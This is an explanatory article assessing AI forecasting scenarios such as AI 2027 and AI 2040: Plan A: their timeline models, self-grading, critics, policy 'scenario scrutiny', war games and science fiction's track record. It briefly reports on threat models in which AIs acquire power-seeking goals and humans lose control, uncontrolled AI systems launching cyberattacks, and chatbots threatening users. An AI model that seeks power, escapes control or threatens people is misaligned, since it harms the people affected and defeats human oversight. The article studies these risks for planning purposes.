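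In December 2024 the team sent out a draft, and more than 100 people commented on it, including congressional staff and people at Washington think tanks. Alexander spent the following months on his rewrite, while the others worked through the comments and built the website.

The team had trend data for some claims and almost nothing for others. Its forecasts of computing power and coding ability came with models and long appendices. For politics, the team mostly asked people in Washington what they expected. In an early draft, the California AI safety bill SB 1047 became law, and the team removed this when the bill did not become law. In the published story, Vice President Vance wins the 2028 election, and Kokotajlo told Sun that readers shouldn't give that detail much weight.

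Lifland gave a more important example in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). In the story, the AIs come to want things that are useful for almost any goal, and want them for their own sake. As he remembered it, the team put the probability of that outcome at perhaps 10% or 20%. They had to give the AIs some goal, and any particular goal is unlikely. A reader of the story can't tell this claim apart from one based on years of data.

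The date in the title was also a compromise. While the team was writing, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, moved from 2027 to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team kept the original date because 2027 was still his most likely single year and because changing the story would have been annoying. This is a disadvantage of the format, since moving a story by a year means rewriting everything that depends on who is president, while a forecaster can revise a number in a second.

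Alexander suggested reading *AI 2027* as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that he thought there was about a 20% chance that progress would be at least that fast. So he, at least, expected progress to be slower than in the scenario.

### Objections to the timeline model

One appendix estimates when AI will become a superhuman coder, partly by extrapolating results from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. The appendix uses the horizon for 80% reliability and puts it at 15 minutes in early 2025.

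The team gave roughly equal weight to two kinds of growth. In one, the horizon doubles at a steady rate. In the other, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes about 4.1 and the third about 3.6. All the doublings there could ever be would then take:

4.5 + (4.5 × 0.9) + (4.5 × 0.9²) + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, or around the start of 2029. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the sum, so the curve would have reached infinity on the same day even if AI systems in 2025 had been able to do only a billionth of a second of human work. Anyone who chose this curve assumed that superhuman coding would arrive within four years, regardless of what AI could do in 2025.

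The pseudonymous critic titotal made the best-known attack on the model. According to jasmi.news's summary, titotal's complaint was that the model's errors gave readers a dangerous illusion of certainty. The team can fairly reply that it used the curve only up to the horizon that would count as superhuman, not to infinity. Some acceleration is also plausible if AI helps to build better AI, but that doesn't justify choosing 10% in particular.

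Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) later wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation of coding and people disagree widely about how much the trend will accelerate. They now give more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

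### Marcus on the story

With help from the novelist Ewan Morrison, Marcus identified literary techniques that, in his view, cover gaps in the argument. One is changing the subject. Marcus wanted to know how a system called Agent-3 works, but the story moves to the President and his advisers, who have seen an early version and agree that AGI is probably imminent. This gives readers the confidence of fictional officials instead of a reason.

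Marcus is right about that, but he is less fair about the technical passages. He compares "neuralese recurrence" and "iterated distillation and amplification" to the positronic brains of *Star Trek*, but both names refer to ideas that researchers had published before 2025. Neuralese recurrence lets a model pass its internal numbers forward as it thinks, without turning them into words. Iterated distillation and amplification repeatedly uses extra computing time to get better answers, then trains a model to give those answers quickly. Still, citing real ideas doesn't show that they will work by the spring of 2027, as the scenario assumes.

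Marcus also estimated the probability of the whole story. He supposed that eight unlikely things all have to happen, gave each a 5% chance and treated them as independent:

0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004, or about 4 in 100 billion

He assumed independence for simplicity, but his result depends almost entirely on that assumption. If AI does take over AI research, the other advances in the story become much more likely. If the first step still has a 5% chance, and each of the other seven has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total probability is 0.05 × 0.5⁷, or about 1 in 2,600. That is ten million times his figure. Neither figure helps much with the main dispute, which is about the story's broad outline.

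Marcus has a stronger case when he complains that the team described no real alternatives. Kokotajlo told Sun that he wanted a tree of scenarios from different authors, so that nobody would mistake one branch for a prophecy. The team held a contest to get them, but only about 15 people entered and most entries were poor.

Marcus also made a checkable prediction of his own, that there was little chance reliable AI agents would truly advance AI research by the end of 2025. If they didn't, he argued, everything after that point in the scenario would be delayed by years, if not decades.

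### The grading of February 2026

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For the quantitative predictions, it compared the actual pace of progress with the pace in the scenario. For example, if the scenario had AI reaching some level six months after publication and it actually took nine, progress would be at 6 ÷ 9, or about 67%, of the predicted pace. The team estimated an overall figure of roughly 65% and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

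The individual results varied widely. The team had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Computing power grew mostly on pace, although the team thought that no company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, and that model came out before the scenario.

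Progress on METR's time horizon has two grades because the graph that the AI 2027 team shared in 2025 contained an error. Progress ran at 66% of the predicted pace when measured against the line on the graph, but at 104% when measured against a typical run of the model that was supposed to have produced the graph.

The grade for AI research speed-up, or uplift, caused more confusion. The newsletter Second Thoughts reported that uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level, then corrected the article after Kokotajlo and Lifland commented that this was a misreading. The two forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of the period, which shifted the whole uplift line down but left its slope about the same.

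Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose the team estimated that AI made research 1.3 times as fast in April 2025 and predicted that it would make it 1.6 times as fast a year later. The team then learns that the true figure in April 2025 was 1.05 and that it has since risen to 1.35. The rise is 0.3, as predicted, but measured from the original estimate of 1.3, the gain is only 0.05 out of 0.3, or 17%.

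The overall figure depends on how the results are combined. The team got 58–66% by averaging within categories and then across them. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, where the predictions had done well, so counting each prediction equally gives computing power nearly half the weight. For example, if those seven were all at 100% and the other eight at 50%, the average would be 73% across predictions, but 60% across five equally weighted categories with computing power as one of them.

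The team preferred the lower figure because its main uncertainty was how capable AI would become with a given amount of computing power, not how much computing power companies would buy. That reason is sensible, and it is reassuring that the team chose the method that made its record look worse.

A pace can be turned into dates by dividing. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and its takeoff lasts for most of 2027. The start of 2027 is 21 months after publication and the end is 33 months after. At 65% of the pace these become 21 ÷ 0.65 = 32 months and 33 ÷ 0.65 = 51 months:

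| Pace compared with *AI 2027* | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The choice of average therefore moves the start of takeoff by almost a year. Dividing also assumes that the pace stays constant, which is doubtful for a process that is supposed to speed itself up. The team expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, so it moved its estimate for takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Lifland's own median for the full automation of coding was later still, in the early 2030s.

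The qualitative grades are harder to use. The story described AI agents as impressive in demonstrations, unreliable in practice and still useful to many companies, which seems right. It put its leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the team thought the real lead was two months at most. Some passages were hardly predictions, since the team admits that its description of how companies train models to follow a written set of rules was already true when it published.

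Vague wording also makes grading harder. In the story, companies update their models "frequently", which one reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project page, took to mean every day or every week. The story also includes no further incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots insulted and threatened users unprompted. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but the team couldn't decide whether this counted against the story, because users had provoked some of the behaviour.

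### How the grades changed during 2026

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the team's estimate of the pace had risen to 70–90% by August. At a pace of 75%, a figure Kokotajlo used, AI would be able to replace a leading company's software engineers by mid-2027.

Part of the change could come from the choice of predictions. The team had removed the old ones, including its inaccurate predictions of benchmark scores for mid-2025 and its accurate predictions of computing power for late 2025. Dropping a prediction once its date has passed is reasonable if the aim is to measure current speed, but readers who want to judge the forecasters' accuracy need all the old misses to stay on the list.

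The August review also acknowledged other errors. In the scenario, China recognizes the importance of AI in mid-2026 and consolidates its projects under state direction, but the team found no sign of this. The largest numerical error was in the forecast of public attention, which expected many more Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem. The survey the team was using showed no increase. The team remarked that AI does seem much more prominent than a year earlier, and wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. They may be right, but almost any forecaster could suggest a better measure after a prediction fails.

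The assessment changed again in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, the amount by which AI is speeding up progress is five months ahead of the scenario. They all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, meaning an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers, would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress.

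The contribution of AI to AI research was one of the story's worst results in February, but by November it had become its most striking success. This contribution is very hard to measure. In August, the evidence on how much AI speeds up programmers included a METR study that found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, and a survey in which Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 times. METR suspected that its figure was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. METR's November estimate is also rough, since METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, the speed-up is ahead of the story by less than the estimate suggests, or not ahead at all.

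In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but still put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting and thought others should have changed their minds months earlier.

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved a long way, both earlier and later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by November he expected a more demanding milestone in 2027. In August, Lifland wrote that he was glad he had distrusted the team's original model, which put superhuman coding in December 2028, because his own guess of 2030 looked better. Three months later, the model's date looked too late, if anything. This doesn't weaken the objections to the model's infinite curve, since a flawed method can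 still produce a good forecast.

Marcus's prediction has also had mixed results. At the end of 2025, AI was helping a lot with coding but much less with the rest of AI research, roughly as he expected. But if METR's estimate is correct, the delay did not carry forward as he thought it would.

### What a good record is worth

The team wrote the predictions, chose which ones to count, estimated some of the results and decided how to average them. Outsiders have checked some of the predictions. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in autumn 2025, found that events the scenario had placed in August of that year had happened by the end of September. It described this as about one month behind schedule, and noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify. Since August was only four months after the scenario was published, a one-month delay means events moved at about 80% of the predicted pace.

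*AI 2027 Tracker* follows 53 predictions from the story and reports that the predicted risks have been arriving before the capabilities. The tracker is independent of the AI 2027 team, but its author also hopes to create a sense of urgency about AI safety.

Counting hits isn't enough either, because predictions differ in difficulty. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and found 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% hit rate would be excellent if each event had looked 10% likely beforehand and poor if each had looked 80% likely. In *AI 2027*, predicting that OpenAI's revenue would reach $18 billion was much harder than predicting that agents would make embarrassing mistakes.

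Selection effects make *What 2026 Looks Like* especially hard to judge. If 100 people had published forecasts in 2021 and each had a 5% chance of looking prescient by luck, about five would look prescient now, and interviewers would seek out those five. Kokotajlo has observed that very few people write scenarios, which weakens this worry, but essays and lists of predictions also compete for attention.

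*AI 2027* is a fairer test because it became famous before anyone knew the results, so it wasn't selected for having been right. But it is one story by one small team, and its predictions are correlated. If AI progress is faster than expected, revenue, valuations and coding scores will probably all beat their forecasts, so 15 successes are much weaker evidence of skill than 15 successes on unrelated subjects would be.

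### How forecasts without a story did

If the authors did well because they know a lot about AI, similar people should do about as well without writing a story. The research institute Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people gave numerical forecasts of AI progress in 2025. Many of them had an outlook similar to the *AI 2027* team's. Half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly.

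| What people forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
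| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The survey respondents and *AI 2027* both overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and the level of public concern. This suggests that the errors came from shared beliefs rather than from writing a scenario. The *AI 2027* team also has ties to the survey and the review. Lifland co-founded AI Digest, which ran the survey, and the AI Futures Project worked with Epoch on the review.

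Revenue is the clearest difference. *AI 2027* came within about 10% of OpenAI's figure, while the survey's median for three companies was barely half the true total. The story may not explain this gap. The survey gave its respondents an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the real total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Epoch calculated that respondents who tripled the correct figure would have reached $19.2 billion, still much too low. But the *AI 2027* team published in April 2025, so it could also use more recent news. Working through a year step by step might still help a forecaster notice how quickly businesses would start paying for AI.

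A story does commit its author to claims that a survey like this leaves out, such as how close the race between companies is and when the Chinese government will act. *AI 2027* was wrong about both, which is useful to know and would not have shown up in a table of benchmark forecasts. Testing whether the format improves accuracy would take an experiment that randomly assigns some forecasters to write a scenario before giving their numbers. The geopolitical tournament came closest and found a small benefit from scenario training, but its questions were about the next few months.

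Epoch also found no statistically significant difference in performance between respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later. This limits what we can learn from any of these grades, because two people can agree about next year's test scores and disagree completely about whether AI will soon run its own research.

The first two years of *AI 2027* mostly describe developments expected both by people who foresee an intelligence explosion and by people who foresee a slower, messier process. Second Thoughts argued that the two groups will make much the same predictions until very capable AI arrives. Lifland thought this went too far, and that careful observers could find evidence earlier. If the chance that events match the story's early chapters is 80% with a fast takeoff coming and 60% without one, the likelihood ratio is only 1.33. A reader who began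 with a 20% chance of a fast takeoff would move to 25% after seeing a match. METR's estimate that AI is already accelerating AI research could have a much higher ratio, because people who expected a slow process didn't expect to see that yet.

### Deciding in advance what a story's success would mean

Readers usually decide what a scenario's success means after they have seen it succeed, when it is easy to exaggerate. Lifland helped run an event where participants considered the question beforehand. According to *Scenario Forecasting Workshop*, participants each wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence, then met in groups of three to discuss and revise their scenarios. For each scenario, readers stated what their median date for superintelligence would be if they had seen the scenario come true up to a given stage. They answered similar questions about the chances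 of humanity losing control and of a good future.

The answers show which parts of a story a reader finds informative. A reader might keep her median at 2040 after stage one, in which AI agents become popular, and stage two, in which they write most software. If her median falls to 2031 after stage three, in which AI runs experiments without supervision, she and the author disagree about stage three and can stop arguing about whether agents will become popular.

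Her answers also have to fit together. Suppose she gives a 30% chance to superintelligence by 2035. She thinks stage three has a 25% chance of happening on time, and that if it does, the chance of superintelligence by 2035 will be 70%. Let x be the chance if stage three doesn't happen on time:

0.30 = (0.25 × 0.70) + (0.75 × x), so x ≈ 0.17

Her estimate has to fall to 17% if the stage doesn't arrive. By the same calculation, a reader who would become more worried if a scenario came true should become less worried if it didn't.

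Nearly all of the 23 people who gave feedback said the workshop was a good use of their time, but they generally got more from writing than from discussion. Lifland thought the workshop was valuable mainly because it made people do something they had already been meaning to do. When Romeo Dean, another member of the *AI 2027* team, helped run a version for a student AI safety group, the organisers dropped the questions about other people's scenarios and had participants forecast seven benchmarks instead. The organisers thought dropping the questions was an improvement, but that seven benchmarks were too many for the time available.

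## Finding flaws in AI plans by writing scenarios and playing games

Readers can grade a scenario forecast only after its dates have passed, but governments have to choose AI policies before then. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), by the *AI 2027* team, argues that writing a story can also expose a bad plan before anyone tries it, a method the paper calls scenario scrutiny.

In scenario scrutiny, a writer takes one proposal and tries to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step the writer asks what happens next, and whether anyone in the story is ignoring a move that would serve them better. If the writer gets stuck, or needs a character to act against their own interests for no reason, the proposal probably has a weakness at that point. This differs from scenario planning, which explores a range of futures.

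### The flaws it can expose

People who try to write a scenario for their proposal sometimes discover that it has very little content. AI Futures Project gives the example of someone who calls for democratic, multinational development of AGI. To write the scenario, they would have to decide which countries get a vote, who controls the computers and what happens when the members disagree, and they may find that they had only meant that democracy is good.

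"Beat China to AGI" is a more definite strategy, but it ends once the race is won. The team quotes the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who imagines that America wins and China responds with a crash programme that will catch up in a year. America could spend that year hacking Chinese laboratories, threatening air strikes, licensing its technology to China or simply enjoying the economic growth. The strategy doesn't specify which of these America should do, so it's unclear what winning is meant to achieve.

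Other proposals depend on a bad analogy. When machines replaced workers in the past, the workers moved to new jobs, so a government might plan to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI. In a story where AI does all knowledge work, an accountant could retrain as an electrician, but the automated researchers might then solve robotics and replace electricians too. The story shows that the policy depends on how quickly robots improve, which is easy to miss when reasoning from the historical analogy. Retraining could still work if robotics took another 20 years, because the accountant would have a second career in the meantime.

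A story can also reveal that a plan assumes people or countries will behave better than is realistic. Countries that sign an AI safety agreement would otherwise be racing each other, so they have a reason to look for ways around it. A writer who has them all comply for ten years needs to explain why. Readers can test the plan further by changing an assumption, such as by asking what happens if the head of an AI company secretly wants to be a dictator, or if China has time to build its own chip industry.

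Finally, a sensible policy may miss the main problem. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a system that makes its research 50 times as fast, but the company doesn't know whether the system is safe, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. OpenBrain can continue and risk losing control of the system, or stop and lose its lead. A law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause would help little with that choice.

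The team accepts that such a law could be useful if the main danger is criminals misusing AI, because courts and companies would still exist to settle the damages. For modest policies like this one, it suggests writing a story in which the policy matters, then asking how much the writer had to change the expected course of events to make that happen.

### How a missing step changed the team's priorities

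The team's best example comes from its own draft, in which it wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. The writers realised that a robust agreement would be much harder to reach without technology for checking that the other side had stopped, and that much of this technology didn't exist. So they added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. They also changed their minds about what governments should do now.

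This is a logical gain of the same kind as Galileo's. The writers had believed that the pause would come early, that it would depend on verification, and that nobody had yet built the tools for it, but they hadn't noticed that these beliefs conflicted. Any reader can check the conflict without trusting the team's forecasts.

It isn't evidence that a pause will happen. The writers put the pause in because they wanted one, and noticing an obstacle should normally make them less confident of getting it. Suppose the tools have a 40% chance of being ready in time, and that a pause has a 30% chance with them and a 2% chance without them:

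P(pause) = (0.40 × 0.30) + (0.60 × 0.02) ≈ 13%

A writer who had forgotten about verification might have put the chance of a pause at 30%. The discovery was still useful, because if the chance that the tools are ready rose to 80%, the chance of a pause would rise to about 24%. These invented figures show how a story can lower a forecast and improve a plan at the same time.

The story helped its writers reach their conclusions, but other researchers reached similar ones by ordinary analysis. Harack (2025) argued in *Verification for International AI Governance* that near-term research and policy could improve the prospects for agreements by reducing the costs and security concerns of verification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a full example treaty, acknowledges that verification could itself leak sensitive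 information.

The lie detector from the team's war games couldn't be used to verify such a pause, because the players needed superhuman AI to build it, and the pause was meant to start before superhuman AI existed.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The finished story, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the authors have America make only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America whenever that is in their interest.

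In the story, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the next year the president proposes joint regulation to China. China accepts because it has similar fears about AI and, since it is losing the race, would benefit from an enforced tie. The two countries declare their AI chips, inspect each other's data centres and slow development to give researchers time to make the systems safe.

The plan's authors think it is unlikely to be carried out. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that five of them gave it a 3–15% chance and thought a race at nearly full speed more likely, at 25–50%. Their analysis also gives the agreement roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these estimates imply only about a 2–8% chance that governments adopt the plan and that it lasts ten years in good condition.

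That would be a terrible record for a forecast, but it doesn't make the recommendation wrong. A doctor can be right to tell a patient to stop smoking even if most patients don't. The more important question is how much better things would go if governments followed the advice, and the authors' estimates of that vary widely.

In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one co-author put the chance of a great future at 95% after ten years of a well-executed Plan A and 20% after a race with no slowdown. Hamamoto reports Eli Lifland's estimates as 42% for Plan A and 10% for the race. Lifland was averaging over good and bad ways of carrying out the plan, which explains some of the gap for Plan A. But their estimates for the race still differed by a factor of two, so writing the scenario together didn't bring their probabilities into line.

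The exercise did change what they thought a slowdown was for. The co-author says that a year earlier, it would have been surprising to hear that a ten-year slowdown could be worse than a five-year one. Researchers might spend the ten years studying systems too primitive to teach them much about later ones. Meanwhile, companies could keep building data centres, and if the agreement collapsed, AI would advance faster than if nobody had slowed down. This is a good argument for planning how to use the time, though the estimates attached to it are still personal judgments.

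### What the critics found

The most basic objection was to the rule about wise American choices. Friedman argued in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a stress test can't assume the political change that the policy depends on. The president in the story seems to command the AI companies, Congress and the courts, although winning an election gives no president that power.

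To find out whether a plan would work, it is legitimate to assume that a government adopts it, just as engineers assume that a bridge has been built when they calculate how much traffic it can carry. But Friedman also shows that this assumption hides a flaw in the bargain. China agrees partly because the deal gives it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and those are the terms that Washington would be most likely to refuse. These terms make China's choice more believable and America's less so, but assuming that the American government adopts the plan shields the American choice from scrutiny.

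Friedman also doubts the timetable. He reports that the project's own assessment lists core verification work as not started or not on track, while the story moves from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Astral Codex Ten says the data-centre monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. Adding a crash programme made the story consistent, but people would still have to build the equipment.

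Zvi Mowshowitz collected many other responses in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Richard Ngo, who had helped critique drafts, complained that readers can't tell which events the authors recommend and which they included for realism. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, pointed him to a supplement that separates the two. The supplement helps careful readers, but most people will read only the story or a summary of it.

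Other critics rejected the premise. The journalist Timothy B. Lee said he hardly knew where to start, because he doesn't share the authors' intuition that superintelligence would be close to all-powerful. Examining the story can't resolve this disagreement, because all of the story's alternatives assume that very powerful AI is coming.

Some objections to the scenario used the same method that produced it. A reader responding to the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues asked why the American government never takes over the AI companies in the story. Voters are alarmed, candidates are competing to sound tough, and the United States has nationalised companies before. Some politician would have an incentive to propose a takeover, whether or not it would be wise, so its absence needs explaining.

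Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* considers what happens if the agreement collapses. Plan A puts America's new data centres in Mongolia and China's in Canada, so that neither country could keep its computers if it went back to racing. Forethought suggests that a cheating country could secretly disable any shutdown mechanism and fly in troops to defend its data centres before anyone destroyed them. To prevent this, it proposes banning each country's forces from anywhere near its own foreign data centres.

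Kokotajlo found another problem after publishing the scenario. In August 2026 he told Lawfare that he might regret having almost nothing important happen in it before the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation would probably come first and make an agreement easier to reach. The team published some tentative proposals for such regulation that month. They had worked on the scenario for more than a year without settling the order of its two main political steps, but writing the steps down made their order easy to question.

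### What other players add

An author writing a scenario alone can have a Chinese negotiator sign a treaty in March because the rest of the story depends on it. In a tabletop exercise, another person plays the negotiator and can instead demand more chips, wait for the American election, or sign and then hide a data centre.

In a typical exercise, a facilitator gives each player a role and some goals, then describes the situation. The players bargain and announce what they will do over the next few months. The facilitator decides the results, moves the date forward and starts another round. AI Futures Project values its own exercise partly because each player pursues the interests of one role, so characters in the resulting story are less likely to overlook obvious moves.

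There is some evidence that acting out a conflict predicts people's decisions better than only thinking about it. In *Role Thinking* (2011), forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong reported how well people predicted the decisions made in nine real conflicts, which were described to them in disguised form. When people imagined themselves in each party's position, students were right 33% of the time and more experienced participants 31%, while guessing would have scored 28%. When groups of students acted out the roles and dealt with each other, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

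This result is a problem for scenario scrutiny by a single writer, because asking what each actor would do is very close to what the unsuccessful participants did. It is encouraging for games, although the groups were still wrong about four times in ten. The conflicts were over matters such as pay and water, and involved ordinary human motives. There are no past AI takeoffs on which to run the same test.

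The lie detector shows how much a game can depend on its facilitator. After one player suggested it, the others had to respond, which led to a coup that nobody had planned. But if the facilitator had ruled that trained officials could beat the device, the treaties would have been in doubt again and the coup might never have happened.

### Whether repeated games agree

In the game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies that are developing increasingly powerful AI. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described 43 games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). In these games, AI races tended to be destabilising, and good outcomes usually required cooperation between rivals. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity and unexpected crises repeatedly changed the course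 of play.

In RAND's Day After AGI games, players act as senior American officials responding to a single crisis, then consider what the government should do today to prepare. One game involves cyberattacks that may have come from a foreign government or from AI systems that nobody controls. The players' preferred response depended heavily on who or what was responsible. The designers had made the source unclear, so the players' uncertainty about it was not a finding. Their discussion was more useful for showing which decisions depended on knowing the source, and therefore why governments might want better ways to trace such attacks.

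The 43 games of Intelligence Rising are much less informative than 43 independent observations. The findings come from the experience of the people who ran the games, several of whom also designed them. If the rules make unsafe AI more likely when teams hurry, racing will look dangerous however many times people play.

AI Futures Project's exercise has the same limitation. Its runs usually end in superintelligence, but they all begin when AI already codes better than any human. The results are better evidence about what players do after that point than about whether the world will reach it.

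The results also depend on who plays. People who volunteer for a game about AI catastrophe probably take the subject more seriously than the average minister, and they face no real consequences if they start a war. Organisers could measure some of these effects by giving different kinds of players the same starting point, and by giving similar players different rules about how quickly AI improves. A result that held under both changes, such as the fragility of agreements, would deserve more weight than one that appeared only under the designers' rules.

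### What success and failure are worth

AI Futures Project calls it "a big red flag" if someone can't write a story in which their policy solves the hard problems. How much that failure counts against the policy depends on the writer. Suppose 30% of policies would work, and a good writer can produce a plausible story for 90% of those but also for 40% of the policies that wouldn't. If she succeeds, the chance that the policy would work rises from 30% to about 49%, and if she fails, it drops to about 7%.

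A less imaginative writer might find a plausible story for only half of the workable proposals. If he finds one for the same share of unworkable proposals as the more imaginative writer does, his failure to find a story lowers the chance that a proposal is workable only from 30% to 26%, because that failure is mostly evidence of his own limited imagination.

Political change is especially hard to imagine in advance. Mowshowitz says that in January 2020 he didn't foresee the unemployment benefits the Trump government would pay during the pandemic. Anyone writing them into a story that month would have struggled to make them plausible, yet they were law within three months. Asking several people with different politics to attempt the story, and letting the proposal's supporters try to repair it, would reduce this problem.

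The team acknowledges that success is only a minimum standard. They compare a scenario to the blueprint and structural calculations that a construction firm submits with its bid. A client would be foolish to hire a firm that couldn't supply them, but supplying them isn't enough to win the contract. The team also warns that writers can grow more confident while still skipping over what they don't understand, and that a plan should work in many futures besides the one in the story.

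The question about incentives also has limits. A reader of AI Futures Project objected that leaders such as Trump act on ego or whim, and that a public insult from Xi Jinping could shift American AI policy without changing the national interest. Someone replied that the question is only a sanity check. A plan that needs a president to behave irrationally could still work, but its author should give a reason to expect that particular irrationality.

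That standard is reasonable, and it applies equally to plans that depend on a president being wise. Plan A deliberately does not meet it for America, so its story can help a willing government decide what to do but offers little guidance on how to get such a government.

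## What speculative fiction can and cannot show about AI

*Plan A* departs from reality in one direction, by making America wise, and tells readers so. Novelists and screenwriters also depart from reality, mostly for a better plot, and they rarely list their changes. People who plan for AI still look to fiction for early warnings. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* claims that science fiction has shown predictive value for discontinuous change, which breaks with existing trends. Its examples are cyberspace, ubiquitous social media and the attention economy, which it says writers explored before they became real. It doesn't name any books or cite a study.

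Fiction's apparent predictions of the internet are less impressive on inspection, because people were already using computer networks when the stories were written. William Gibson coined the word "cyberspace" in a 1982 short story and used it again in his novel *Neuromancer* (1984), where people plug their nervous systems into a shared hallucination made of data. By then researchers had been sending each other email for more than a decade. The novel's future also still has payphones. In Orson Scott Card's *Ender's Game* (1985), two children gain political influence by arguing under false names on a computer network that resembles social media. Usenet, a worldwide discussion network, had been running since 1980.

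Frederik Pohl and Cyril Kornbluth's 1953 satire of a world run by advertising agencies supports RAND's view on the attention economy. But in 1971 the economist Herbert Simon explained the mechanism without a story, pointing out that abundant information makes attention scarce. In at least the first two cases, the writers seem to have extended a trend already under way.

### What a fair test needs

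People who list fiction's correct predictions start from what happened and look back for stories that match. The University of Warwick's *Prescience prediction extrapolation* says such lists are common on websites and in newspapers, usually with a word like "eerie" in the headline.

A fair test would start with books that nobody had chosen for their accuracy, such as every novel shortlisted for the Hugo Award in the 1960s. One group of readers would list what each book depicts. Once the list was complete, a second group would score every item for accuracy, including failed predictions such as food pills and cities on Venus. For comparison, they would also need to score nonfiction forecasts from the same period, such as the survey of expert predictions that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer published at RAND in 1964.

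Even this test has a problem, because the readers already know how the century turned out and might notice the accurate passages more easily. The only complete solution is to draw up the lists from today's novels and compare them with what happens later.

The misses matter because science fiction contains so much. Suppose 20 technologies broke with existing trends during a century, and novelists had described 15 of them beforehand. That sounds like remarkable foresight. But suppose people also imagined 1,000 technologies that never arrived, and novelists had described 600 of those:

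likelihood ratio = (15 ÷ 20) ÷ (600 ÷ 1,000) = 1.25

Someone who read about one of these technologies in a novel should have raised their estimate of the chance that it would arrive from about 2.0% to about 2.4%. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to know the real ones.

### The Titan and the Titanic

In 1898 Morgan Robertson, a former merchant sailor, published *Futility*, a novella about the Titan, the largest ship afloat and supposedly unsinkable. One April night the ship hits an iceberg in the North Atlantic, and nearly everyone aboard dies because there are too few lifeboats. Fourteen years later the Titanic, which was 883 feet long to the Titan's 800, sank in much the same way.

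Popular accounts usually leave out the rest of the story. The Titan is sailing from New York, whereas the Titanic was sailing towards it. Earlier in the voyage, the Titan cuts another ship in half and doesn't stop to help. The hero ends up on the iceberg, where he fights a polar bear. The 1912 edition, published after the Titanic sank, gave the Titan a greater tonnage and more powerful engines, so how closely the two ships' figures match depends partly on the edition.

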